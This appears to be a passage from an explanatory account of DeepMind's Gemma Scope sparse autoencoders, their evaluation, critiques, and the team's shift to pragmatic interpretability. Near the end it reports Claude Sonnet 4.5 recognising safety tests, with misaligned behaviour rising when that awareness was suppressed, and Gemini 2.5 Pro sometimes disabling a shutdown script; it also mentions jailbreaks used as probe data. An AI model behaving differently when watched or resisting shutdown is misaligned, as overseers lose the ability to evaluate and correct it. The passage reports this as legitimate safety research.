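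### Storing and loading 20 pebibytes

Lieberum led the evaluations, the writing of the paper, and the work to speed up the training code and data loading. Rajamanoharan led the training.

The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text, with the largest dictionaries getting the most. To avoid rerunning the language model for every SAE, they ran it in advance and saved the activations. For one site in one layer of the 9B model, activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, which Google DeepMind compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. By the team's calculations, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Saving the activations also let the team retrain SAEs with new settings whenever they wanted.

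Reading the stored activations then became the bottleneck. An SAE has only two layers of weights, so each training step is short. A batch for a dictionary of 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips. Training a single SAE on the 9B model without delays requires more than a gibibyte of data per second. Many SAEs differed only in size or sparsity and needed the same activations. The team therefore set up servers that read each slice of data once and passed it to several training jobs. A job that fell behind could get the batches it had missed when the server went through the data again. This meant that the jobs did not all receive the same data in the same order, but the team thought the tradeoff was well worth it.

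The project used over 20% of the computing power it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The main argument for releasing the results for free was that few groups outside industry could have afforded this much computing.

### How the team tested the SAEs

Lieberum and colleagues call SAEs "still an immature technique" and say researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. They therefore reported several measures.

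Their main test replaced a site's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the language model ran on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each, and measured how much the model's loss rose. Letting an SAE use more latents nearly always lowers the added loss, so they plotted added loss against the average number of active latents. SAEs on the residual stream added more loss than the others, even though they left about the same share of the variance unexplained. This is probably because later layers receive all their information from earlier layers through the residual stream, while a single MLP or attention layer contributes only a small part of it.

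The added loss also depended on the text. Of the datasets the team tried, it was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text.

To study dictionary size, the team trained matched SAEs with between 16,000 and 524,000 latents. At a given sparsity, larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions. But some of the extra latents come from feature splitting, in which one latent breaks up into several narrower ones. A latent for colours, for example, might become separate latents for red and blue. The L0 penalty may also encourage a single latent for a common combination, such as "red car", because one active latent adds less to the penalty than two. Lieberum and colleagues did not know whether this would make SAEs more or less useful.

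The Gemma Scope team relied on the earlier JumpReLU study for evidence on interpretability. In that study, human raters judged latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs at three layers of the 9B model and found them about equally interpretable. In an automated version of the test, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would be active. The designs hardly differed on this test either. These comparisons justify choosing JumpReLU for its better reconstructions, but they do not show that any of the designs finds the features the model uses.

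The team also tested whether SAEs trained on a base model, which has only learned to predict text, work on its chat version. They collected 1,024 responses from the 9B chat model and reconstructed its activations with SAEs trained on each model. The base model's SAEs added almost as little loss as the chat model's, but left noticeably more of the variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that matter less for predicting the next token. If so, the added loss would not reflect some of the features that make a chat model different.

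The paper ends with a list of open problems, written by Nanda. The problems include whether SAEs "really find the 'true' concepts in a model" and whether SAEs can improve performance on practical tasks over fair baselines. The team took up the second question in 2025.

### Random networks get similar scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good scores show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the original and the randomised models. A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, then tried to use them to tell correctly highlighted words from incorrectly highlighted ones.

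In many settings the scores were similar, especially in the larger models. But the scores fell nearly to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's embedding, so the test can produce low scores. A possible explanation for the similar scores is that language is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves much of that sparsity. A latent that is active only on one particular word is easy to explain, whether or not the network has learned anything.

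In trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in randomised models they tended to remain active on only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that some latents reflect learned computation. They recommend that researchers always compare against a random network and measure how abstract the latents are.

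Their experiments used TopK SAEs with much less training than Gemma Scope's, so they do not show how a randomised Gemma 2 would score, but they do weaken the automated scores as evidence for any SAE. This objection does not apply to Gemma Scope's main test, the added loss, because that test makes sense only for a model that predicts text well. However, the added loss does not measure whether people can understand the latents. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods produced signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

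### The case for going back to neurons

A second challenge is to the reason for building SAEs. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have grown outwards from one idea. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Cammarata had helped to find the original evidence for superposition in an image model, and now thinks he misread it. In early audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted positive and negative activations separately and estimated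 that about 90% had one main job. He warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

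Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested sparsity in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised MLPs, called experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applying the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also notes that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert out of the count. These results don't refute the claim that each neuron has a main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But someone tracing a computation has to deal with all the active neurons, and in large models there are far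 more than a person could read.

Even if the case for neurons is right, it covers only part of what Gemma Scope does. The residual stream has no neurons, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition there but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, an SAE might be unnecessary for an MLP but still useful for the residual stream.

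Neurons also have the practical advantage of needing no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used selected neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Lieberum's team had compared its own SAEs with the same kind of classifier in 2025.

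## The 2025 test of sparse autoencoders and what the team did next

The comparison appeared in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a progress update by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Lieberum is sixth of the eight authors, but he is not on the contributor list of any of the short reports that make up the update. Its conclusions are therefore the team's and are little evidence of his own opinion.

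The team had put much of its effort into SAEs without a good way to tell how useful they were. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with hard problems, such as noticing that a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already make possible something that simpler tools do not. The researchers wanted a task that they could score objectively, that other people cared about, and that SAEs might do well on, so they chose detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful.

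### Why the team expected an advantage

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which uses every number in an activation vector. An SAE probe uses the SAE's latents instead, and a sparse probe uses only a few of them.

Any probe can learn patterns that hold in its training data but fail elsewhere. In an early version of the team's data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could score well by detecting question marks. Such a probe would misclassify a harmful question.

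The team expected linear probes to do better on familiar kinds of prompts, because they learn from labelled examples and SAEs do not. It expected probes that used a few SAE latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts. It assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each had its own latent or small group of latents. A probe limited to a few latents would have to rely on those concepts, while a linear probe could more easily learn accidental patterns.

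### The test and its results

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the two harder to tell apart, the researchers added jailbreaks, texts designed to stop a model from refusing, to some of the harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as one that includes a harmful request but asks only for its word count.

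For the main test, they used prompts from other sources, two jailbreaks the probes had not seen, and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 held-out prompts of the same kinds and 3,850 of the new kinds. All the probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on held-out prompts of familiar kinds and 0.999 on the new kinds.

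Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 latents could, and they did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompts, but they did distinctly worse on new kinds, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its score was 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. The reconstruction therefore seems to leave out some of the information that helps a probe generalise.

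Smith and colleagues suspected that Gemma Scope's chat SAEs were at a disadvantage because the team had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without replies from the chat model. They tried training new SAEs on real chats and training the existing ones further. Both helped about equally, but further training closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Resetting some latents to make room for chat-specific features made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's own prompts to the training data.

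The SAEs did help the researchers discover the question-mark problem, because one of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to detect question marks. The researchers then cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed.

### From the result to the decision

Smith and colleagues wrote that the result was disheartening but not enough by itself to change course. They argued that the large investment in SAEs rested on the hope that SAEs would split activations into a nearly complete set of clean concepts and so help with almost everything. If SAEs did this, a few latents should be enough to recognise an important concept, and it should be easy to find tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods.

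A few latents were not enough in this test. Other groups had found negative results for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). The clear successes were mostly in narrow settings, such as recognising a type of computer code for searching text. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and that the field had probably over-invested in them. It decided to do less basic research on SAEs but keep using them where they helped.

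The weakest step is the assumption that a good SAE would pass this test. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case a linear probe can add up many weak signals that a sparse probe would miss. The SAE may also have latents for accidental patterns that are as clean as those for the real signal. Alternatively, Gemma Scope's latents may be too inaccurate, or the dictionary may lack the ones that matter. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were partly true, and were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here. Still, they considered it a bad sign for practical use that SAEs did not isolate a concept that people want to monitor.

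The linear probe's near-perfect score also left the SAEs almost no room to do better. Their clear loss is still informative, because the team had said beforehand that coming close would be encouraging, but a harder task would have been a better test of the original prediction.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes under harder conditions: few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They used 113 datasets and asked how much a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary classifiers. SAE probes beat the ordinary classifiers on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve results.

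SAE probes won on 19.6% of the datasets, up from 2.2%, when they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in a text. But the figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers also gave an ordinary probe access to the whole text.

This study supports the team's conclusion but is not fully independent evidence, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-authored both papers, and both papers rely mainly on Gemma Scope. Smith and colleagues also mention a contrary result from Anthropic, in which SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

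In all these tests, the researchers knew which concept they wanted to detect. SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, and Smith and colleagues remained optimistic about using them to investigate mysterious failures. But Kantamneni and colleagues, who used SAE latents to find faults in datasets, found they could get similar results by examining the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

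### Whether the result counts against interpretability in general

Sam Marks, who had previously used SAEs to trace circuits, disputed the team's reading in an exchange copied into the post's comments. He argued that sparse probes might not generalise better even with a perfect SAE. In his view, the experiment tested a claim that isn't specific to SAEs, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts.

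Marks also thought that when a simple baseline beats an SAE, researchers should often become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole, depending on the baseline. If a linear probe helps researchers find a fault in a dataset, one interpretability method has matched another, and the result weakens only the case for SAEs. But a linear probe that merely sorts prompts into harmful and harmless doesn't explain anything about the model. If it beats an SAE, the task needed less interpretability than people had thought.

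Nanda replied that he had changed his view because of several failed applications and known flaws in SAEs, as well as this test. He still counted the large gap against SAEs, because it implied they had not found the right concepts. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the test. Arthur Conmy, another author of the update, agreed with most of Marks's argument and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

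Another commenter suggested that an SAE might have found the model's own concept, which could differ slightly from the one in the human labels. A linear probe trained on those labels would then score higher even if the SAE described the model better. To avoid this problem, the commenter proposed testing the methods on predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

Marks saw more promise in cases where researchers have no data that separates a wanted signal from an unwanted one. He and his colleagues had worked with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies but had also learned to use gender. They removed the latents related to gender, without needing labelled examples in which gender and profession were uncorrelated. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, and Marks accepted this as a sign that the task was easier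 than expected. He maintained that few other methods could attempt a harder version. The harmful-intent test did not cover this use, because the team had the labels it needed.

### Why the team released a larger set of SAEs

In December 2025, nine months after the update, the team released Gemma Scope 2. Callum McDougall led the work, and Lieberum is fourth of six authors on the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The paper credits Lieberum and Vikrant Varma with the main design of the original training code, which the team adapted for the new release.

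In March the team had decided to do less research on improving SAEs, but this did not rule out supplying them to others. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions this decision and expresses hope that the release will still be useful to other researchers. McDougall and colleagues add that the first release had led to good work by outside groups, and that more researchers were using SAEs to study complex behaviour. They were more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and debugging strange behaviour than in new SAE designs.

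| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of 27B | All layers of Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat versions | Three layers of 9B | All layers of all five sizes |
| Transcoders | One set, for 2B | All layers of every model |
| Dictionaries that span several layers | None | Four layers of every model, and all layers of 270M and 1B |

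Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored activations and over a trillion parameters across all the trained dictionaries.

The team made several changes to address problems it had met before. It trained the chat SAEs on the chat models' own replies, starting from SAEs for the base models, as the March update had recommended. It also used Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the model's activations reasonably well without the rest. This helps with feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a narrower latent already covers them. For example, a latent for animals might stay inactive on "dog" because there is a separate latent for dogs.

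The L0 penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so a few can be active almost all the time, and these are often hard to interpret. Following an experiment in the update, the team also added a penalty for very frequent activity, which removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. Smith and colleagues had warned that such a penalty might only split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to understand.

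### How transcoders make attribution graphs possible

An attribution graph is a map of the latents that led a model to a particular output on a particular prompt. Ordinary MLPs make such a map hard to draw, because a neuron's response to one input depends on all its other inputs. A transcoder replaces the MLP with latents that each read one direction from the residual stream and write another. If the attention weights and the normalisation are held fixed, everything between one transcoder latent and the next is addition and multiplication by constants. At a single token position, the direct effect is

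effect of latent i on latent j = fᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here fᵢ is how active the earlier latent is, dᵢ is the direction it writes, and eⱼ is the direction the later latent reads. If fᵢ is 2 and the dot product of the two directions is 0.3, the earlier latent adds 0.6 to the later latent's input. Effects that pass through attention heads to other positions add up in the same way. Using a method that Anthropic developed, researchers compute these effects for all the active latents and then remove those that matter little to the output.

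A model may compute much the same feature gradually over several layers, in which case separate transcoders need a latent for it in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single latent that reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders with a skip connection, a learned matrix that handles the approximately linear part of the MLP's computation and leaves the rest to the latents.

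McDougall and colleagues compared these designs on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, using the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to complete the abbreviation. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for any given share of the total influence on the output, and skip connections helped both types.

The published comparison covers one prompt in a small model. It shows that the graphs are more compact, but a compact graph could still misdescribe the model's computation. The best design, the cross-layer transcoder, is also computationally demanding because its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team trained them only for the two smallest models.

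Attribution graphs also don't explain why a head attends to one position and not another, a question that was central to the Chinchilla study. They hold the attention weights fixed, so they can show only what the head copies.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025, shortly before the new release, the team announced a wider change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists eight authors for that statement. Lieberum is not among them, so the statement is not evidence of his own views. He is also not an author of *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026), a paper from the team on whether people can follow a language model's reasoning.

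In the statement, the team gives up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Its new goal is to help make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, turns out well. The team recommends that researchers choose a problem that matters for this goal and find a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem that they can study in current models. It advises trying the simplest methods first and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

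The main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour but often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers made a vector from the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to understand the whole mechanism, and SAEs did no better than the simple vector.

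The team regrets that in 2024 it measured progress on SAEs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations. It could not say how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would let anyone do. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had learned little from the first half of that year's work and more from practical tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but did worse than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

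In the statement, the team also concedes part of Marks's argument. It defines mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to explain its behaviour, which excludes a probe that only monitors prompts. The team now wants to work on anything that involves either internals or explanation, including methods that only read what a model writes. In one experiment, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

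The main objection is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. On this view, asking how research will be useful within ten years steers people away from the deepest questions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum post, similarly describes full reverse-engineering as a slow bet whose benefits cannot be specified beforehand, and criticises judging work by a chosen measure.

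The team accepts that undirected research sometimes produces major breakthroughs, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. It wants some researchers to continue with full reverse-engineering, but thinks too many already prefer curiosity-driven work. Its compromise is to let researchers explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they have found. The test can be as simple as predicting what a change to the model will do. A project can be extended once without such a test, but the team advises against extending it again.

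The two sides disagree most about what should count as progress in the meantime. The authors want to judge reverse-engineering by what it makes possible on practical tasks, whereas their critics expect the most important discoveries to look useless by that standard for years. The authors reply that long projects usually consist of shorter steps and that researchers without regular feedback can easily fool themselves, as the authors believe they themselves did with SAEs.
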